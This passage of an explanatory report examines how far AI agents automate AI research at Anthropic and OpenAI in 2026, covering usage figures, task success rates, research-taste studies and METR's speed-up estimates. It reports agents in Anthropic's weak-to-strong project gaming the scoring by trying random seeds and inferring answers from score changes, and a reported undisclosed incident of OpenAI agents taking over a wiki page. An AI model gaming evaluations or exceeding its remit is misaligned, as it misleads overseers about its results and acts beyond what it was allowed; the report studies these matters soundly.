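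According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. This closely resembles level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person still corrects and approves the work, so Claude doesn't run a quarter of Anthropic's research by itself. The one-quarter figure is compatible with the 80% share of code because Claude can write nearly all the code for a project in which a person decides every step.

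Any such share depends on how the company lists and weights the tasks. If Claude leads three short tasks out of ten, its share is 30% by number but may be only 10% when tasks are weighted by how long they used to take. If the company instead weights tasks by the hours people currently spend on them, a task almost disappears from the total once Claude can do it in minutes, because people then spend hardly any time on it.

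The experts in the ABC News article reacted differently to the trend. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, saw research at Anthropic approaching full autonomy and called the project probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that developers have used models in supporting roles for years. He thinks attempts to have models train new AI systems have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Both could be right about the facts, because AI's share of the work can rise quickly if it takes over hundreds of routine tasks, even if it contributes no new ideas.

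Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) already provides an outside check, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person therefore still has to define the task, which is often the hard part of research.

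The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so a system that often fails could still qualify. OpenAI states in the same report that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system is meant to advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, so it would do more than carry out tasks that others have defined. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards this goal but does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement.

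### Running time and spending

The most widely repeated figure in the September report is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so each human workday came with about 25 hours of agent time. That is roughly equivalent to one agent running day and night, or six agents running for about four hours each. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

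Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions against reading the number as three extra researchers for every human one. An agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds as much running time as one that finds a serious bug in the same time. But an agent can write in minutes what takes a person all day, so an agent's hour may be worth more than a person's. Running time alone is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

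Spending has a similar limitation. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. The median had risen to $2,400 by the report of November 18, according to OpenAI, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. These figures are based on the prices outside customers pay, not on OpenAI's own computing costs. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

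At $2,400 a day, a university group would pay about $600,000 a year for each researcher, assuming 250 working days. Mink suggests in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to new models and budgets of this size could widen the lead of the largest companies. But a large bill doesn't show that the research went well, because having ten agents try the same idea costs ten times as much as using one.

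The use of AI has grown so fast that results cannot have grown at the same rate. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the median active user in the research department generated 56 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. People across the company were switching from chatbots to agents, which produce a great deal of text as they work, and OpenAI does not claim that research became 56 times faster.

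### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI used Epoch AI's six phases to break down the text its agents produced. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

This last result fits the view that people still set the direction, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning. The decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while its code takes thousands of lines. Even if an agent made half of a laboratory's important decisions, planning might still account for very little of the text it writes.

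A drop in requests for human help is a less direct sign, but it may be more convincing. OpenAI's researchers have an internal channel for asking other teams for technical help, and the number of new posts there has fallen. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also saw fewer people come, and one team stopped holding them. The company looked for signs that the questions had moved to another channel run by people and found none. These are only a few observations, but nobody had set out to reduce the number of posts, whereas staff may run more agents just because they know their company wants them to.

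The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August 2026, though the company has tracked it only since January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, but that its researchers also had much more compute. More compute can increase the number of experiments even if the agents have not improved.

### How often agents finish alone

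OpenAI's November report gives the rate at which agents complete tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how that rate changed for two groups of tasks, divided by how long a person would probably need to complete them.

| Estimated time for a person | Finished unaided in March 2026 | Finished unaided in October 2026 |
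|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differ even more between types of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. This is probably because agents monitoring a training run have clear signals to respond to, while serving code has to be fast and correct across many machines at once.

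Udinmwen's article overstates the second rate when it says that agents fail at 75% of such tasks, because that figure includes tasks that an agent finished after one correction from a person. The 46% rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they presumably keep many that they expect an agent to get wrong, so it does not show that AI now does 46% of the research that takes two to four hours.

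Mink points out that OpenAI, in its September report, used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Mink also notes that OpenAI made no controlled comparison.

### Why the mix of tasks matters

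A success rate can rise even if agents do not get better at anything. Imagine a laboratory that delegates only two types of work, with OpenAI's October rates for each: 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks, the overall rate is 30%:

0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25% ≈ 30%

If researchers then delegate more monitoring, until it makes up four tenths of the tasks, the rate rises to 47%:

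0.4 × 79% + 0.6 × 25% ≈ 47%

The agents' overall success rate can change because researchers give them a different mix of tasks, even if the agents are as good as before. As agents improve, researchers trust them with harder work, so the rate may stay flat or fall even though the agents are better at every type of task.

OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated in 2026, and monitoring was one of the categories that grew. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because three hours of watching a training run and three hours of writing serving code fall in the same group. Still, the change in mix probably does not explain the whole rise. In the example, monitoring had to quadruple its share to raise the rate by 17 points, while the actual rate for tasks of two to four hours rose by 23. Results on Anthropic's training-code test, where the task stays the same, also improved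 greatly. A laboratory could settle the question by giving each new model the same set of old tasks.

### Other developers

Much less is public about Google DeepMind. It has reported what AlphaEvolve saved in its data centres and in training Gemini, but these results come from one system and don't show how much of the daily research AI does. Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that an automated researcher was still a few years away (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Elon Musk said in March 2026 that people at his company xAI were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as its Grok models improved, but the remark, reported by ABC News, included no figure that anyone could check.

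The public evidence on Chinese developers is mostly about what their systems can do. *Frontis-MA1*, for example, reports medals in machine-learning contests. Contest results don't show how much of a company's ordinary work a system does, since staff may not use a capable agent if they don't trust it or lack the chips to run it. Chan and colleagues point out that, across the field, most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect automation in practice.

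Outsiders have tried to fill the gap. In October 2026, the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented a new report as a rare look at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards self-improving AI. Relying on the companies' own accounts is risky. Fortune (2026) reported that, just as OpenAI was publishing its September figures, evidence emerged that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed.

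### From activity to progress

The figures are good evidence that AI is now part of nearly all the practical work at two leading laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that their researchers no longer use it only for occasional snippets of code. The two companies are competitors and measured different things, but both found steep growth in use and better results on longer tasks.

OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research. But it writes that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort.

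A laboratory's total chip use can hide a sharp fall in work on its newest models. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical abilities in cyberattack. In the following week, the number of chips OpenAI assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total was almost normal.

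## What human ingenuity still contributes

Researchers at the leading laboratories now hand over much of their coding to AI but still make most of the big decisions themselves. Those decisions depend on what researchers call research taste, the judgment of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up an approach. This judgment matters because an agent that runs every experiment perfectly can still waste compute on ones that aren't worth running.

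"Ingenuity" covers several abilities, and AI is better at some than others. In the imaginary household-budget project, somebody has to decide that wrong sums matter more than slow replies, and think of adding refunds to the practice problems. Somebody also has to work out whether a two-point rise in the model's score is progress or luck, and call the project off if the next three training runs bring no improvement.

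### Choosing problems

People still choose the problems that AI laboratories work on. "People still set our research priorities," OpenAI wrote in September 2026, when high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text its agents produced. According to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), METR assessed the risks from agents inside four frontier laboratories and saw no sign that any of them let agents set its research agenda or budget. However, a laboratory might keep these decisions to stay in control of its own direction, even if an agent would choose equally well.

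Scientists elsewhere already ask AI what to investigate. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring a field, the scientists often asked the AI for things to investigate, but when developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Asking for suggestions doesn't mean they followed any of them.

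*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI judges research proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by a Claude model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored clearly higher and the researchers felt confident. They estimate that another researcher would pick the same winner 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

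With only 92 pairs, the model's score could be off by about ten points either way. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose two proposals addressed different questions, a task closer to choosing between problems. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This suggests that good researchers in this field partly differ in taste, so a model that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

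Models also tend to judge research proposals too favourably. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 real proposals to see whether they could spot unsound methods before anyone spent time or compute on them. According to Kanke's summary, the models leaned strongly towards approval. An agent with this bias would use a laboratory's chips to run experiments that a sceptical colleague would have rejected.

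### Having new ideas

Sakana AI's AI Scientist, first released in 2024, develops a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers written by the system's second version to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. They gave one paper an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned.

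Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana's staff thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The staff had also picked the three from a larger batch, so people supplied some of the judgment. The successful paper reported that a proposed training technique had not helped, which suited a workshop devoted to negative results. The episode is good evidence that AI can produce a competent small paper but weak evidence about originality, since reviewers at such a workshop mostly judge whether the work is sound and interesting enough to discuss.

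Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford recruited over 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas. In a second study, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned human or AI idea. Once reviewers could see the results, the advantage of the AI ideas disappeared.

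A likely reason is that an idea's defects are hard to see in a short proposal. An idea can look new only because several people tried it and gave up without publishing, or because it needs data that nobody has. These studies used a 2024 model, however, and current models are far better at research tasks.

Kanke's own study gave six recent models seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026, and asked each model, working alone and then as a team, for five small experiments inspired by each paper. A separate agent carried out the experiments, and other models reviewed the 415 proposals. The reviewers considered 194 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, and about 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction. On one paper, all four larger models started with the same experiment, both alone and as a team.

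The agents were no better at choosing among their own ideas. Their top-ranked experiment matched the reviewers' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it did so more often than the experiment the agent had written down first. The study compares models only with each other, so it cannot show whether human researchers would have proposed fewer obvious experiments. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, produced two thirds of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper, which suggests this kind of originality varies a lot even among the strongest models.

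*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, does use human research as its standard. It gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with the papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026. Human papers do not closely resemble each other either, so the baseline is how well the 2026 papers match one another. The AI proposals matched those papers at 18% of that baseline for ideas and about 26% for the literature they cited.

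The agents often found the same problems and motivations as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches or plans. This goes against the common view that people supply the direction and AI can fill in everything else.

Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review AI proposals and real papers without knowing which was which. The proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests they weren't generally opportunities that researchers had missed by following fashions. But the models in the study included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and a laboratory would use stronger models for its own research.

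In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) looked for originality in experiments that models had designed to solve eight AI research problems. They had a model sort 540 of the final solutions by how much was new. Most of the weaker solutions tuned a known recipe, and most of the stronger ones combined known parts in a new way. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any solution by the human experts who worked on the same problems. Of the experts' solutions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts, and 8% changed a part. Both people and AI may be unlikely to invent new components in a few days on a set problem.

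### Judging results and knowing when to stop

The main purpose of Jaffe and Sherburn's test was to measure judgment separately from coding skill. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while another model, the same one in every run, writes the code. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt on each problem set the standard. Every attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. The measure is a ratio:

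compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' cost. OpenAI's o1, a leading model in 2024, scored 0.07. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

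This is the strongest evidence that AI can acquire at least part of research taste, but it is limited in two ways. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of the time taken, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so the models have mostly become quicker at reaching a good solution. The problems also came with a fast and reliable score, which real research usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts had not attempted this harder version.

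The records of these attempts also show that the strongest human experts are still better at telling real improvements from chance variation. They began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. In the household-budget project, if two identical training runs can differ by two points, a two-point gain from the refund problems may be due to chance, and a team that builds on it may work for weeks on an effect that isn't there.

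Fable 5.1 was also slow to drop ideas. It tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas the human experts typically changed one thing at a time. As a result, it seldom had a chance to stop partway, and it usually cancelled an experiment only because something had broken. OpenAI had noticed a similar weakness in its older model GPT-5, which could follow unproductive lines of reasoning if nobody corrected it.

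Some of this may be easy to fix. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, and it began to write down its predictions in advance, along with the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4, although the data are also consistent with no gain.

Humans intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI, but that figure doesn't distinguish between rescuing an agent from a dead end and giving it access to a file. Only the first would be evidence that the agent's judgment fell short.

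### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic compared Claude's judgment with that of its own researchers, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Its staff found 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that temporarily led the session off track. They showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step.

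The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Anthropic says it chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so these results don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

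The second set has the opposite slant, because it leaves out the researchers' mistakes. How a model would do on ordinary work depends on how often researchers go astray. Suppose that every decision is either a detour or a strong move, that d is the share of detours, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. The share of decisions on which it beats the researcher is then:

0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

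If one decision in five is a detour, the model would win about 29% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours, which seems unlikely for people who build frontier models. A model that often suggests a better step when a researcher has gone wrong could still be valuable, provided the researcher can tell when to follow its suggestions.

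The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either percentage alone because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. At that sample size, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Claude was also the judge, and a model may favor suggestions that resemble what it would have written. Newer Claude models may be better at writing such suggestions. In the check on strong moves, the judge sided with the human about four times in five, so it doesn't always favor Claude, but it could still have a milder bias. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions either, so the judge had to compare the known outcome of the researcher's path with a predicted outcome for the model's. Problems that would have emerged from trying the model's plan could therefore go unnoticed. A better test would run both next steps and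 compare the results, though this would take a lot of compute.

### Agents that studied how a weak model can teach a strong one

If agents can try enough ideas, they may not need good taste. The best case for this is the April 2026 project in which Anthropic's agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of the performance gap it closed:

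share of gap closed = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. The two human researchers closed 23% of the gap at best, which would put the strong model at 64.6%, and the nine agents closed 97%, which would put it at 79.4%. The researchers spent seven days, while the agents worked for 800 hours in total, at about $22 an hour.

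The agents had far more working time than the researchers and were free to invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. But the agents designed all the experiments, and some of their successes were in directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. A researcher with conventional taste might have ruled those directions out. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) therefore suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste.

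But people did more here than the headline result suggests. They chose the problem because it has a single objective measure of success, built the scoring, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without those starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still closed almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers did. But when Wen and colleagues went further and prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents did worse than with no workflow, because they could no longer run a quick test that used few resources before committing to an idea.

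People also had to oversee the scoring. The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and used the changes in score to work out the correct answers. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

The methods, which the agents had developed on a dataset of chat answers, also worked unevenly on other tasks. The best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, both well above the human baseline. The second-best closed 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems, performance improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. They tried only that one method, and they suspect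 that they applied it too simply.

Running many experiments can substitute for research taste only when each experiment takes little time and compute. In this project the strong model had 4 billion weights, and each training run took less than two hours. At that scale a laboratory can test hundreds of ideas that turn out to be wrong, but it can't do so when each attempt is a full-size training run. It then needs taste to guess which small-scale results will hold up.

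In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents' best methods significantly reduced them. People had again supplied the measures, this time public benchmarks, and Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for misaligned behaviour in the real world.

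### Whether models will learn taste, and whether they need it

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire. It points to skills that once seemed equally out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny. The rapid gains in Jaffe and Sherburn's test fit this view. Some researchers are already trying to train taste directly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the research community's response to published work as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that models learn to recognise and propose ideas with high potential impact.

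A second argument is that AI research rarely needs brilliant ideas. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark argues that the field is mostly more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity, because most progress is incremental. Clark thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but may not need them to automate its own development, though progress would be slower without them. Anthropic's essay makes the same argument, but it is not independent support, because Clark co-founded the company and co-wrote the essay.

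Clark doubts that AI can produce radical ideas, partly because a Gemini system that tried about 700 open mathematics problems found only 13 solutions, just one of them of real interest. AI has solved much harder problems since. But mathematicians had already stated those problems, and computers can check proofs. Someone starting a new line of AI research has to define the problem first and can't check the answer in the same way.

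Anthropic argues that even if AI never acquires the taste to choose research directions, it will speed up research by taking over everything else. By Amdahl's law, if choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does the rest instantly, the researcher can direct up to 20 times as many projects. This assumes that choosing well takes no longer per project when there are more projects to think about, and that the laboratory has enough chips to run them all.

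Those who put more weight on rare ideas can argue convincingly that incremental work relies on a framework somebody had to invent. Thousands of small improvements to language models were possible only because of the Transformer, so counting how often big ideas come along understates how much progress depends on them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a growing number of AI researchers consider the language-model approach a dead end and want new architectures. If they are right, a system could keep improving language models without reaching the goal.

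Agents making incremental progress may also stall sooner than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares research to picking the apples an agent can reach. Based on a loose reading of the evidence as of March 2026, it estimates that agents could make about as much progress on an optimization problem as a professional would in a month, before they stalled and needed a stronger model or a better harness.

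The other difficulty is feedback. Reinforcement learning works best with quick, checkable results, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good, and nobody finds out what the rejected alternatives would have produced. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes this lack of clear signals for learning and evaluation as the central problem in the field. Community approval could serve as a substitute, but it rewards popular work, so a model trained on it might learn to follow fashion. Expert opinion is another option, but the researchers in the *TASTE* study hardly agreed with one another until they had talked.

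AI research has better feedback than most sciences because many experiments finish within hours. Laboratories that use agents also accumulate full records of failed ideas, which published papers leave out. Wen and colleagues propose training future agents on these records. This could plausibly teach a model which experiments tend to work, the part of taste where AI is already strong. It would help less with choosing what to work on for the next five years, since even a large laboratory makes few such choices and learns slowly how they turned out.

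In the near term, the pace of AI progress seems to depend more on incremental work than on big ideas. If big ideas come years apart, a laboratory can rely on people for them and still gain a great deal from automating the work in between. It is unclear whether incremental work would be enough for a system that improves itself with no people involved. Anthropic acknowledges that more compute and data may not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, although it considers a stall unlikely.

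### What the pay offers of 2025 show

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times later reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Companies trying to automate AI research were evidently willing to pay this much for a few human researchers.

The offers can make financial sense even if these researchers are not irreplaceable. If a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, someone whose slightly better taste makes that compute 1% more productive is worth $100 million a year. A company may also hire from a competitor to learn its unpublished methods and slow its progress, though this explains Deitke's offer less well, since he came from a start-up.

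The offers also came before most of the improvement in AI's judgment, including the faster gains that Jaffe and Sherburn measured from December 2025. High pay is compatible with automation being close, because as AI makes coding and experiments cheaper, the remaining human decisions become more valuable until AI can make them too. The bidding shows that companies thought human judgment was scarce in 2025, but it is weak evidence of how long it will stay scarce. If companies stopped making such offers while spending more on compute, that would be better evidence that they expect AI to take over those decisions.

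## Whether AI has sped up AI progress

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, and AI's help with the research is probably the main reason. METR reached this conclusion in November 2026 after eleven weeks of work at the company. If METR is right, the second premise of the argument for self-improving AI already holds at one leading laboratory. But METR could not publish most of its best evidence, and the data it published could have other explanations.

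### Coding speed, researcher uplift and capability acceleration

People who ask how much AI speeds up AI research may mean any of three quantities. Coding speed-up is how much faster someone produces a given piece of code. Researcher uplift, which Anthropic polled its staff about, is how much more a researcher gets done overall, including thinking and experiments. Capability acceleration is how many times faster models improve than they did in an earlier period.

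Suppose the team with the household-budget problem gets its practice-problem program from an agent in one hour instead of eight. The coding speed-up is 8. If the lead researcher now finishes two such projects in the time one used to take, the researcher uplift is 2. The laboratory's models may still improve less than twice as fast, because improvement also depends on the supply of chips and the second project may be less worthwhile than the first.

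Progress in AI capabilities can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI's help, such as a faster-growing supply of chips or an unusually good idea. Explaining a speedup therefore requires different evidence from measuring it.

### METR's randomised trial and the attempt to repeat it

The best way to measure a coding speed-up is to decide at random when developers may use AI. METR did this between February and June 2025 with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

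The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of AI now. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both results are statistically consistent with no effect, and METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

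Some developers refused to take part in METR's study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

If developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts three of them to one hour and the other seven to nine hours. AI saves 34% of the developer's time, but if the developer keeps the first three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

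It has considered shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same tasks. A trial inside a frontier laboratory would be even harder to run, so estimates for these laboratories rely on indirect evidence.

### Kwa's estimate from the amount of code

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold rise in merged code per person that Anthropic had reported might imply about researchers' total output. Kwa divides research into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results, and combines them in a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

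research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. The formula says that more code always helps, but helps less and less if the other work does not grow too. Kwa sets β at 0.5 and assumes that AI gives no help at all with the other work. Eight times as much code then gives:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The result depends heavily on β. If coding took up 30% of the job, the same formula would give an uplift of 1.9, and if it took up 70%, 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median answer among the people asked, but is quite unsure of it.

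Another assumption matters much less than one might expect. Code may be a poor substitute for other research work, as a left shoe is for a right one, or a good substitute, as margarine is for butter. Kwa repeated the calculation for a range of cases:

| How well code replaces other work | Coding speed-up needed to explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
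|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (the formula above) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers gain little from writing more of it, so they spend most of their time on other tasks. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, and the time this frees raises their total output. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same increase in code. Very different coding speed-ups are therefore compatible with almost the same researcher uplift.

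Amdahl's law limits the gain to 2 when AI speeds up only half of the work, but it assumes that every project needs code and other work in the same proportions as before. An uplift of 2.83 is possible if those proportions can change. Kwa points out that if they were fixed, code output could at most have doubled, because researchers would have had no use for more. It rose eightfold, so either the extra code replaces some of the other work or much of it has little value.

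Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. METR's 2025 trial offers some data on how much wordier AI's code is. Ten developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the simple formula would then give an uplift of 2.1. A more detailed version, in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, gives 1.8 to 2.1.

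Researchers may also ask for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. At METR, Kwa has seen colleagues generate a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redo a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. Some people may simply enjoy generating code. If the amount of code as valuable as the old kind had only doubled, and the rest were worthless, the uplift would be just 1.4. One reader replied to Kwa that product teams can now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

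The uplift could also be higher. If AI made the other work even 1.3 times as productive, it would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. After weighing the reasons on both sides, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so the laboratory's research as a whole speeds up by less than its researchers do. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

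research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. An uplift of 1.8, at the low end of the estimates that allow for wordy code, makes it 1.4 times as fast. Research would double in speed only at an uplift of about 3.5. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was still well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. But the exponents are rough guesses, and nobody has measured them at Anthropic.

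### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

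The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

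The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines the results of many benchmarks on a single scale, so researchers can compare an old model with a new one for which the old tests are too easy. On the original index, Epoch AI gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and the October 2024 version 134. The second score could be off by about four points either way, as much as the difference between the two, so a trend across many models is more reliable than any single comparison.

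METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth. It based its overall conclusion on this comparison and on evidence it could not publish.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
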